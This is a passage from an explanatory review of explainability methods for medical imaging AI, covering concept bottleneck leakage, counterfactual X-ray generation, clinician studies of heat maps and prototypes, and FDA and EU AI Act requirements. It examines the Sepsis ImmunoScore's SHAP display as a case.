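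The explanation is reliable only to the extent that each score measures the concept it is named for and nothing else. Suppose the CNN tends to give spiculated cancers a score of 0.97 and spiculated benign masses 0.91. Both scores indicate spiculation, but the second model can use the difference to tell cancers from benign masses, a problem called leakage. The hidden information could come from anything in the image, including a hospital's marker, yet the display would attribute its effect to the margin.

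*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as occurring when a predicted concept Ĉ carries more information about the diagnosis Y than the true concept C does. This is written I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In inter-concept leakage, the score for one finding carries extra information about another finding.

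One test for leakage is to replace all the predicted scores with the true values. Accuracy should stay the same or rise. If it falls, the second model was using something besides the concepts. Another test is to shuffle the concepts and check that accuracy drops to chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied both tests to models of everyday photographs. Its own design showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" model, a type meant to avoid labelling concepts by hand, leaked strongly.

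Developers can reduce leakage by rounding each score to 0 or 1, so that 0.91 and 0.97 become identical. Rounding also discards information about uncertainty, because 0.49 becomes 0 and 0.51 becomes 1. Representing each concept by a longer list of numbers to gain accuracy tends to increase leakage, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). *Measuring What Matters* (2026) likewise reports task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.098 for a version with longer lists, though these figures come from a single training run.

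A fourth design in that comparison, ECBM, had a leakage score of only 0.002. It predicts the diagnosis from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept scores do not have to carry hidden information. This also makes its explanations worse, so a low leakage score is reassuring only if the diagnosis depends on the concepts.

Labelling is the main practical obstacle. Ten findings on 10,000 mammograms require 100,000 judgements, which would take one radiologist about 280 hours at ten seconds each. The list of findings also limits the model, since a sign of cancer missing from the list can contribute only through leakage. Le and colleagues consider it an open question whether less laborious sources, such as the text of radiology reports, could be as effective at preventing a model from using shortcuts.

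### Altering the X-ray until the answer changes

A generative model can produce an altered version of a scan as the counterfactual. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) made such images for a CNN that separates normal X-rays from those with lung opacities, which they called pneumonia. The CNN classified 91.7% of its test images correctly.

The method trains two generators. G adds signs of pneumonia to a normal X-ray x, and F removes them from a pneumonia X-ray y. Two discriminator networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generators are trained to minimise the sum of four losses. C is the classifier's output, a pair of probabilities for (normal, pneumonia).

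| Loss | Formula | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | log[1 − D(G(x))], and the same for F | A result that the discriminator D takes for a real X-ray |
| Cycle, with a weight of 10 | ‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖ | Keeping the patient's anatomy, so that a return conversion restores the original |
| Identity | ‖G(y) − y‖ + ‖F(x) − x‖ | Leaving an image alone if it already belongs to the target class |
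| Counterfactual | ‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖² + ‖C(F(y)) − (1, 0)‖² | A change in the classifier's answer |

If the classifier still assigns an altered X-ray an 80% probability of being normal, the counterfactual loss for that image is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. If the probability is 10%, the loss is 0.02.

The first three losses come from an existing method, CycleGAN, which learns the difference between two collections of images without using the classifier. Its altered X-rays changed the classifier's prediction only 37.75% of the time. Adding the fourth loss raised this to 94.68%. A convincing "healthy version" of an X-ray may therefore explain nothing about the classifier.

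Mertes and colleagues then compared these images with LIME and LRP heat maps in an online experiment with 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw 12 X-rays with one type of explanation, could use a slider to fade between the X-ray and the explanation, and had to predict the CNN's answer. The CNN had misclassified half of the X-rays. The counterfactual group predicted its answers better than the other groups did, by about one and a half standard deviations. Its members were also more satisfied, and more of them said the CNN relied on opacity. The LIME group trusted the system about as much as the counterfactual group did, despite understanding it less well.

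The advantage of counterfactual images in predicting answers comes partly from the design of the task. They always change the image toward the opposite answer, so if moving the slider clears the lungs, the CNN's answer must have been "pneumonia". A heat map doesn't reveal the answer this way. The descriptions are better evidence of understanding, but the team scored them on the assumption that the CNN used opacity, because its training labels recorded opacity.

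Mertes and colleagues also warn that experts may find the changes exaggerated, because the loss pushes the classifier toward complete certainty. A target such as (0.49, 0.51) would give subtler images, though they did not test it thoroughly. A network for 14 mutually exclusive diagnoses would need 91 pairs of generators, one for each pair of diagnoses.

### Mistaking the generator's errors for the classifier's reasons

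A generator learns from real images of each class, so it can learn associations that the classifier does not use. If many patients with pneumonia in the training data have a tube in the chest, the generator may remove the tube along with the haze. Suppose the classifier's score falls from 0.85 to 0.20 when both are removed, but would have fallen to 0.21 if only the haze had been removed. The tube barely affects the score, yet a doctor comparing the original and generated images would reasonably conclude that the classifier uses it.

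The opposite error is harder to notice. If the generator cannot draw fine hairs or small lettering, its images cannot show that the classifier relies on them. The generator might also change the classifier's output through faint pixel patterns, like those in Zhang and colleagues' altered X-rays, while the visible changes have little effect.

Looking carefully at the images is a poor safeguard. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists who viewed X-rays one at a time detected few of the generated ones.

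The most thorough attempt to control these errors is a 2023 audit of five classifiers for skin lesions, two of them smartphone apps. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two image collections. They modified an existing method so that the generator learned to alter a feature only if this moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. They then produced a more benign and a more malignant version of each photograph. If a generator blurs every image, the blur appears in both versions, so a person comparing them is less likely to mistake it for a reason behind the classifier's output.

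The team discarded pairs that had visible artefacts or whose images fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of images, without knowing which version was which, and described the differences in their own words.

Many of the differences made medical sense. The most common difference for every classifier was darker pigment in the lesion, which almost always pushed the answer towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. But the classifiers also responded to hair, to brown spots on the surrounding skin and to how pink the whole picture was. In ordinary photographs, the malignant version consistently had darker surrounding skin, most often for a classifier trained only on light skin. The generators changed skin tone and lighting together, so the audit could not separate their effects.

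DeGrave and colleagues checked the effect of colour without a generator, by shifting the colours of 20,260 images with a simple formula and rerunning the classifiers. Making the images pinker shifted one classifier's output towards benign and another's towards malignant, matching the counterfactuals. This is strong evidence about colour, but most of the other features can't be altered one at a time as reliably. How often a feature differed is also a poor measure of its importance, because it depends partly on which features the generator can easily draw and which ones a dermatologist notices.

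### Penalising attention outside the lesion

Developers can also use explanations during training to discourage shortcuts. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. The total loss was

L = L_class + α × (1 − share of the highlighted area inside the boxes)

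where L_class is the usual penalty for wrong answers and the highlighted area is the top half of the Grad-CAM map. They trained 224 networks, covering seven findings, eight versions of the loss and four values of α.

In the example given, peak accuracy fell by about 1%, and the heat map became more concentrated on the abnormality. Increasing α moved more of the map's total colour into the boxes, but the maps missed more boxes entirely, and a smaller share of the maps' brightest half fell inside them.

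A low penalty is hard to achieve for small lesions. If a box covers 10% of the image and the highlighted area covers 50%, at most a fifth of the highlighted area can fall inside the box, so the penalty is at least 0.8 even for a perfect map.

Faruqui and Dubey describe the improved maps as more faithful, but they measured only agreement with the boxes, which is a measure of plausibility. The network may have learned to produce a better-looking Grad-CAM map while still relying on a shortcut, because a late-layer cell inside the box can respond to a marker outside it. A stronger test would cover everything outside the boxes and check whether the guided network's score changes less than the ordinary network's.

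### What each method requires from the developer

| Method | Does the classifier change? | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | No | Example images of each concept and access to a layer's outputs and gradients |
| Counterfactual images | No | A generator trained on many images, with gradients from the classifier |
| ProtoPNet | Yes, with new final layers and retraining | Only the diagnosis labels |
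| Concept bottleneck | Yes, with a new design and retraining | Labels for each finding, in most versions |
| Explanation-guided training | Yes, by retraining the same design | Boxes or outlines of the lesions |

A manufacturer can use TCAV and counterfactual images to examine a network already on the market without changing its predictions. A hospital usually cannot do this, because commercial software does not expose the gradients. The other three methods produce a new classifier, whose accuracy the developer has to measure again.

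A generator can learn from the average output of an ensemble of networks, so one counterfactual image applies to the whole ensemble. Concept vectors must be computed separately for each network, because the networks' layers do not correspond. Adding the scores of several ProtoPNets can improve accuracy, but each network has its own prototypes, so the doctor has several sets of matching patches to check.

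## How clinicians' diagnoses change when image explanations are shown

As with risk scores, researchers can isolate the effect of an image explanation only by comparing clinicians who see it with clinicians who see just the prediction. To test whether a heat map helps clinicians notice wrong predictions, the study must also include cases the model gets wrong.

### A biased model whose heat maps gave it away

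In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, the participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and saw their laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

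Each participant assessed nine patients. According to the medical news site The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports that three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

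One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour's team expected participants to notice this and disregard the prediction.

Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy rose or fell from there, in percentage points.

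| Source of the predictions | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost with the biased model. Healthcare Dive reports that this recovery was 2.3 points and not significant. If the maps had worked as a warning, they should have helped far more with the biased model than with the standard one, where they added 1.5 points. Participants seem to have treated the maps from both models much the same. Most of the lost accuracy came from participants diagnosing diseases the patients did not have.

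Random assignment makes the comparison between the two columns fairly reliable. The gains over the baseline are less certain, because the cases without AI always came first and participants may have improved with practice. Participants in an online survey also don't face the pressures of a ward, and they can't go back and examine the patient again as a doctor there could.

One likely reason the maps did not help participants notice the bias is that nearly 67% of them did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. A doctor who does not expect this kind of error has little reason to see colour over a collarbone as a sign of it. The colour could also mean either that the network is using bone density or only that the heat map is imprecise, as Grad-CAM's maps often are.

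A doctor who guessed that the network was relying on bone would still have to work out that thin bone indicates old age and that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. Even then, the doctor might not object, because pneumonia is more common in old people. Jabbour's team suggested that clinicians may need training with such maps, and that a written explanation might work better. A sentence such as "this prediction is based mainly on the patient's age" would be harder to misread, but the study did not test one.

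### Models that are more accurate than their users

In three other studies, the model was probably more accurate than the clinicians working alone, so anything that made them follow it more closely could improve their results, whether or not they understood the explanation.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The participants first worked without the model. At least a day later they saw the same images with the model's estimate, and after at least one more day they also saw its explanation. The model was a version of ProtoPNet, which displays matching patches from training images, called prototypes. The team pruned the model's weaker connections so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average,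 up from 42%.

The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the prototypes. Only the first drop was statistically significant. The team tested the second drop as if different people had taken part in each stage, which can hide a real effect, but a paired test on the ten participants' published changes also finds no significant difference (p of about 0.35).

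The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, and none of the participants had trained to do it by eye.

The average change was small, but some individual changes were large. Six participants became more accurate with the prototypes and four became less accurate. The largest improvement was 7.1 days, for a participant whose agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of the images. The largest decline was 4.6 days. Another participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". This person's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error grew by 4.4 days.

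Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether participants followed the model at the right times. They counted a response as appropriate if the participant moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their first guess, or did not move towards it when it was no closer. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old, the participant first guesses 230 and the model estimates 210. Moving to 220 is appropriate, but staying at 230 is under-reliance. With the prototypes, the share of appropriate responses rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was not significant.

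Confidence rose slightly but significantly, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5. Trust in the model did not rise, and participants were less comfortable using such software in their own practice at the end of the study than at the start.

The result was similar for brain tumours. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

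With the predictions alone, the surgeons had already matched the model's accuracy of 88.0%. To do much better, they needed the heat maps to show them which predictions were wrong. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, note that 31% of the decisions surgeons changed because of the explanations changed for the worse. If the other 69% changed for the better, a net gain of 0.8 percentage points over 875 readings means that the heat maps altered only about 18 decisions.

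Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations significantly improved dermatologists' diagnostic accuracy. In their study, 76 dermatologists each judged 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles. They first saw a classifier's diagnosis, and in a second phase they also saw an explanation that named a feature of the lesion and marked its location. The classifier had learned these features from dermatologists' annotations, so its explanations used terms the participants already knew.

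Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did not change. The improvement was significant among the 51 whose eye movements the team tracked with a webcam, but not among the 25 who used a dedicated eye tracker.

The main weakness is that the explanations always came in the second phase, after the dermatologists had already judged the same images. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but the research they cite is about radiology. The dermatologists may also have followed the classifier a little more often the second time. In the 753 readings in the eye-tracking analysis, they disagreed with it 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them.

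An earlier study by the same group found a smaller, non-significant gain. Its system showed every feature the classifier predicted, including doubtful ones, whereas the newer system showed only the feature predicted with the highest confidence. The shorter explanation may have helped, but the newer classifier was also more accurate, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image.

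### Heat maps in a working emergency department

All of these experiments took place away from patients, but *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that doctors used at two hospitals in Southern California during the first wave of the pandemic. The software coloured each chest X-ray according to the probability of pneumonia at every pixel, and doctors could open this version beside the ordinary image. The team left out an overall probability so that doctors would interpret the image for themselves.

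Over a month, the team questioned 45 emergency physicians about 202 X-rays. For 41 of the X-rays, the physician said the heat map had contributed to a decision, most often about treatment, further tests or how long the patient stayed in the department. Only six responses mentioned the final diagnosis. Several physicians said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the map, and some of those tests were positive.

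The study by Carlile and colleagues does not show that physicians kept their diagnoses after seeing Grad-CAM heat maps in real practice, although Ud Din and colleagues cite it as evidence of this. Carlile and colleagues did not measure diagnoses before and after the physicians saw the map, and they had no comparison group. They also did not use Grad-CAM to make the map. The network's task was to mark areas of pneumonia, so the coloured image was its prediction, not an explanation of it.

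The study is more useful as a rough indication of how rarely such software affected care, since physicians reported that it had no influence in 80% of cases. Even that figure is uncertain, because the survey was voluntary and those who answered may have been unusually keen on the tool or critical of it.

### The wider evidence

Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of image-reading software, and found 51. The median number of clinicians per study was ten. They rated 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because they automatically gave that rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians. Four studies took place in real or nearly real clinical conditions, and the evidence included almost nothing on patient outcomes.

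The table covers the studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The row for diagnostic decisions overstates how effective explanations are, because the review accepted studies that compared AI plus explanations with no AI. It counted the neurosurgery study as positive because of the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that rise came from the AI's predictions, not the explanations.

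The safety tests measured whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Both positive results came from displays designed to make readers weigh alternatives. One showed similar past cases and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, but the studies had only 16 and 10 participants, respectively.

In one of the two negative studies, clinicians followed the software's advice 86% of the time and accepted it even in cases that the researchers had included because the advice was wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. In the study with mixed results, prototypes and scores for named features made six clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions.

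Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples or medical concepts are more promising than heat maps. This is plausible, but their strongest evidence for examples is Mertes and colleagues' experiment with counterfactual images. Few participants in that experiment had worked in health care, and none had to make a diagnosis.

The review of 51 studies also omits the fetal ultrasound study, the melanoma study and Jabbour's experiment, which had almost four times as many participants as the largest study in the review. Adding the ultrasound study would weaken the case for examples, because its prototypes brought no significant gain, while adding the melanoma study would strengthen the case for concepts.

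Three small studies of prostate MRI come closest to comparing explanation types on the same task. In one, ten radiologists rated heat maps and similar attributions poorly because the maps located lesions inaccurately. In a companion study, attributions did not help ten readers find more lesions. In the third, seven readers used interactive explanations based on medical concepts and scored the scans more accurately. The studies also differed in design, so the concepts may not account for all of the improvement.

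### What radiologists ask for

For *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents. Forty-two of the 46 said they could not trust a model without explainability. But most also said an unexplained model could have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. When judging a model's output, they ranked its accuracy first, its confidence second and the quality of its explanations third.

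The most popular requirement, chosen by 86% of senior radiologists and 70% of residents, was that a model should base its predictions on relevant features. Heat maps came next, at 79% and 65%. Senior radiologists chose standard scoring systems, such as the BI-RADS categories for breast imaging, as often as heat maps, but no resident chose them. The senior group had only about 14 people, so these percentages are rough. Counterfactual explanations were the least popular, at 33%.

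Heat maps are therefore popular even though they added little in the studies with hospital clinicians and neurosurgeons. The demand for familiar terms has somewhat better support, since the melanoma system and the most successful prostate study both used language that specialists already use. The low demand for counterfactuals is weak evidence against them, because about half of the respondents had no significant experience with machine learning and may never have seen a counterfactual explanation.

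Most of the senior radiologists worried about biased training data, but only half thought that an explainable model would reveal the bias better, and the rest were unsure. Jabbour's results support their doubts, at least for heat maps shown to doctors with no training in reading them.

### Why the results differ

Clinicians' accuracy depended far more on whether the model was right than on whether it came with an explanation. In Jabbour's experiment, replacing the standard model with the biased one lowered accuracy by 14.2 percentage points without heat maps and by 13.5 points with them. Adding an explanation changed average accuracy by less than three points in Jabbour's experiment, the neurosurgery study and the melanoma study.

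This also limits what can be concluded from the positive results, since the explanations in those studies could have helped merely by being persuasive. The dermatologists looked harder at lesions when they disagreed with the classifier, and the explanations did not seem to change this. When they disagreed, their eyes rested on 38% more points if they saw only the prediction, and on 36% more if they also saw the explanation.

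The type of explanation may matter, but these studies cannot rank the types. Dermatologists shown explanations in medical terms and sonographers shown prototypes had about equally large gains relative to how much the gains varied between participants (0.29 for the dermatologists and 0.31 for the sonographers). Only the dermatologists' gain was significant, because only the melanoma study had enough participants to detect a gain of that size.

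Expertise explains little of why some clinicians in these studies gained more than others. The dermatologists' years of experience barely correlated with how much they gained from the explanations (−0.08). Among the sonographers, neither age, experience nor earlier opinions about AI predicted who would benefit, although a study of ten people could easily miss such a link. In the insulin study, however, only the junior clinicians gained significantly, though their gain came from the recommended dose and the explanation together.

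The best predictor of improvement in the ultrasound study was how helpful participants found the explanations after using the prototypes. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the reduction in their error. In the intensive care study, by contrast, doctors' ratings did not match how much they had looked at each explanation, and in a study covered by Ud Din and colleagues' review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations. A hospital would therefore have to compare its staff's diagnoses with and without an explanation to know which of them it helps.

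## What regulators ask for and what an authorised device shows

Neither US nor EU law requires a manufacturer to show that an explanation improves clinicians' decisions. In the United States, explanations matter mainly in determining whether software is a medical device, because software that lets clinicians check the basis of its advice may not count as one. The EU treats most diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires manufacturers to make its output interpretable to users.

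### When US law exempts software

Congress created the exemption in 2016. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a monitoring device.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's recorded symptoms or test results.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
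- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions, but it is not binding. The current version, dated 29 January, makes only a minor correction to the 6 January version.

To support independent review, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's intended users and patients and list its inputs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant information and flag missing or unexpected values. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, so a tree ensemble can qualify even if it is too complex for anyone to read.

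The FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review software's advice on a critical, time-sensitive decision, because there is unlikely to be enough time. It cites automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it, and argues that urgency makes this bias worse.

The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the FDA supports this concern with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. That is thin support, but later experiments have shown that clinicians often follow wrong advice. The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that having time to review the advice is enough to prevent this. In Jabbour's study, a biased model misled participants even though they were answering an online survey, with no emergency to attend to.

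The time limit excludes many risk scores. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would be a regulated device if it predicted a heart problem within 24 hours. eCARTv5 also predicts events within 24 hours, so it is regulated.

### Whether a SHAP plot or heat map would be enough

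A CNN that analyses X-rays fails the first condition because its input is a medical image, so no explanation of its output, such as a heat map, can exempt it. The same applies to a tree ensemble that uses image features from a CNN. Software that uses only a radiologist's written report can still qualify for the exemption.

The FDA's guidance mentions neither SHAP nor heat maps, but one of its examples indicates what a SHAP plot could contribute. The software in the example suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the written report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA would still regulate it because clinicians cannot tell which information the software uses, have too little detail about the development and validation data to judge whether the results apply to their own patients, and cannot see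 which key variables influenced the recommendation.

A SHAP plot would address the last problem and part of the first, but it would not meet the condition alone because it would not supply the missing details about the data. Clinicians would also have to understand the plot, and many of those in the German heart failure interviews were unsure what the values meant. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the information, but it sets no test of whether the model actually used the displayed variables.

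### The Sepsis ImmunoScore

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, estimates whether an adult has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. In April 2024 it became the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis that the FDA authorised. A clinician who suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture requests the score once, like a laboratory test, and the software does not monitor the patient afterwards.

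The FDA's decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, lists 22 inputs: age, six vital signs and 15 blood tests. Twelve are required, and the software estimates any of the other ten that are missing. A random forest of 1,000 trees produces a prediction, which a logistic regression converts to a score from 0 to 100. Prenosis checked the four risk categories against physicians' diagnoses in 698 patients.

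| Category | Score | Patients | Share with sepsis within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 12.2 | 232 | 3.0% |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 12.7% |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 36.6% |
| Very high | 87.2 or more | 33 | 69.7% |

As with eCARTv5, the score is easy to mistake for a probability. In a finer breakdown, 41% of patients with scores between about 50 and 67 had sepsis, as did 42% of those with scores between about 67 and 87. These rates are lower than the scores, probably in part because sepsis was more common among the patients Prenosis used to set the scale. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024), in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, report a rate of 32% in that group and 22% in the validation group.

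This affects the explanation too, because the SHAP values add up to the score. A blood test result that raises a patient's score from 60 to 80 gets a long bar on the screen, even though patients with those two scores had about the same observed risk.

### What the clinician sees

The result screen shows the score and category above two lists, one of "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis" and one of parameters decreasing it. Each entry has the recorded value, the time of collection and a red or green bar whose length represents the SHAP value. The screen also lists any inputs that were unavailable.

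The FDA's summary includes an example with a score of 92. A respiratory rate of 63 breaths a minute heads the list of parameters increasing the risk, followed by a systolic pressure of 77. The parameters decreasing it include a white blood cell count of 11.5, slightly above the usual range. A clinician would normally take a raised count as a possible sign of infection, so this entry could seem wrong even if it describes the forest correctly.

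The summary warns that the bars explain only how the software calculated the score and do not indicate a parameter's clinical importance. The warning is sound, but on-screen headings such as "Increasing Risk of Sepsis" suggest an effect on the patient. "Raising the score" would instead describe what a SHAP value measures.

Prenosis's software estimates each SHAP value from 100 random samples rather than with TreeSHAP. According to the FDA's summary, it does this because exact calculation takes a lot of computation. TreeSHAP could quickly compute exact values for the forest's output, but not for the final score, which a logistic regression has rescaled. Sampling works on the final score but adds random error. If a variable's contribution has a standard deviation of 10 points between samples, the average of 100 samples has a standard error of 1 point. The software starts from the same random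 seed every time, so the same inputs always produce the same bars, and running it again does not reveal the error that remains.

### How Prenosis tested the explanation

To test reproducibility, Prenosis made 200 slightly altered copies of each validation patient's data. It added random noise within accepted limits of measurement error, such as 4 breaths a minute for respiratory rate, 15% for lactate and 1 °C for temperature. It then calculated an intraclass correlation for each variable's SHAP values. In its simplest form, this is

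ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance from the noise)

A value of 1 means the noise has no effect. The targets were above 0.90 for the ten most important variables and above 0.75 for the others, and no variable was to fall below 0.50. Every variable met its target except temperature, which fell between 0.50 and 0.75. The FDA's summary attributes this to the large amount of noise added to temperature.

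The test compares patients with one another, whereas a clinician looks at how the bars rank for a single patient. Suppose a variable's SHAP values have a standard deviation of 6 points between patients and 2 points from noise. Its ICC is 36 / (36 + 4) = 0.90. If two such variables truly contribute 5 and 4 points to one patient's score, and their errors are independent, noise will reverse their order about 36% of the time. So the ranking on the screen can be unstable even when every variable is close to its target.

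The summary concludes that the SHAP values are "adequately reproducible and correct", but the test supports only the claim that they are reproducible. A program that ignored the forest and drew longer bars for values further from normal could also give highly reproducible results. To test correctness, Prenosis could have compared its SHAP estimates with those from many thousands of samples, or replaced the values of the variables that had the longest bars and measured how much the score changed, but the summary reports neither check.

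Prenosis also tested the screen with 30 clinicians, half of them nurses. At least a day after being trained, they joined a video call and answered questions about a picture of the screen, with the manual available. The questions covered whether they understood the SHAP values and found them useful. All 30 passed with scores above 90%. This shows that trained users can read the display in a calm setting, but not that the bars help them recognise when the device's score is wrong.

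### Evidence for the score and for its explanation

The evidence for the score itself is much stronger. It scored 0.81 for separating patients with sepsis from those without it at three hospitals whose patients Prenosis had not used for training. The FDA's summary describes these hospitals as also independent of the tuning sites, but its table lists two of them among the hospitals that supplied tuning data, so the test was probably a little less independent than it appears. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and López-Espina, 2026) reports 0.82 for 6,027 patients at seven sites, compared with 0.69 for the National Early Warning Score.

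| Question | Score | SHAP display |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | 0.81 against physicians' diagnoses | No direct test reported |
| Does measurement error change it? | Typical standard deviation of up to 7 points | ICC above 0.90 for the top ten variables |
| Do users understand it? | All 30 passed | All 30 passed |
| Does it improve decisions? | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the score affects clinicians' decisions. A study of 5,000 patients, due to run until December 2027, is meant to assess the score's use and impact, according to the trial listing on Syfrah. The stated goal does not include assessing the explanation.

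The FDA did not make the explanation a condition of authorisation either. In its classification order, the FDA (2024) set special controls that every device of this type must meet. Manufacturers must test the software on representative patients, check how errors and missing values affect the output, and show that users can interpret the results. The labelling must describe the data, the performance in different groups of patients, and the situations in which the device may perform worse. After launch, manufacturers must monitor performance and inform users about it. A competitor could meet all these requirements without showing which variables produced a patient's score.

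### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, generally classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Article 13 requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known limitations and any features that help to explain the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it.

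Neither article specifies a technique. A provider could probably comply without a heat map if the instructions and the display let a radiologist interpret the result. An unfaithful heat map could make compliance harder, since it would lead users to misinterpret the output.

Article 86, the *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets people affected by a decision ask the organisation using the AI for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A SHAP chart would not be enough, because it explains the model's score, not the doctor's decision. The right applies only to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage. Most diagnostic software is instead high-risk under the separate rules for regulated products, so patients do not have this right when a doctor uses it.

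None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products.

The duties for medical devices may also change before then. *AI Act Documents* reproduces a new paragraph that allows limits on specific requirements, including those on transparency and oversight, where product law already gives equal or better protection. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to another section of the Act's product list. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to products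 in that section, so under the proposal any duty to make a diagnosis interpretable would have to come mainly from medical device law.

### Validation or explanation

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods cannot justify trust in an individual prediction. A heat map marks a region but does not identify what in that region mattered, so radiologists assume it was whatever seems plausible to them. The explanation may also be wrong, which adds a second source of error. They recommended thorough validation on varied groups of patients instead, and considered explanations more useful to developers looking for faults. The philosopher Alex London had made a related argument in 2019, using the example of aspirin, which doctors had evidence for and prescribed for decades without knowing how it worked.

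Later studies of clinicians mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues, because explanations often raised confidence without clearly improving accuracy.

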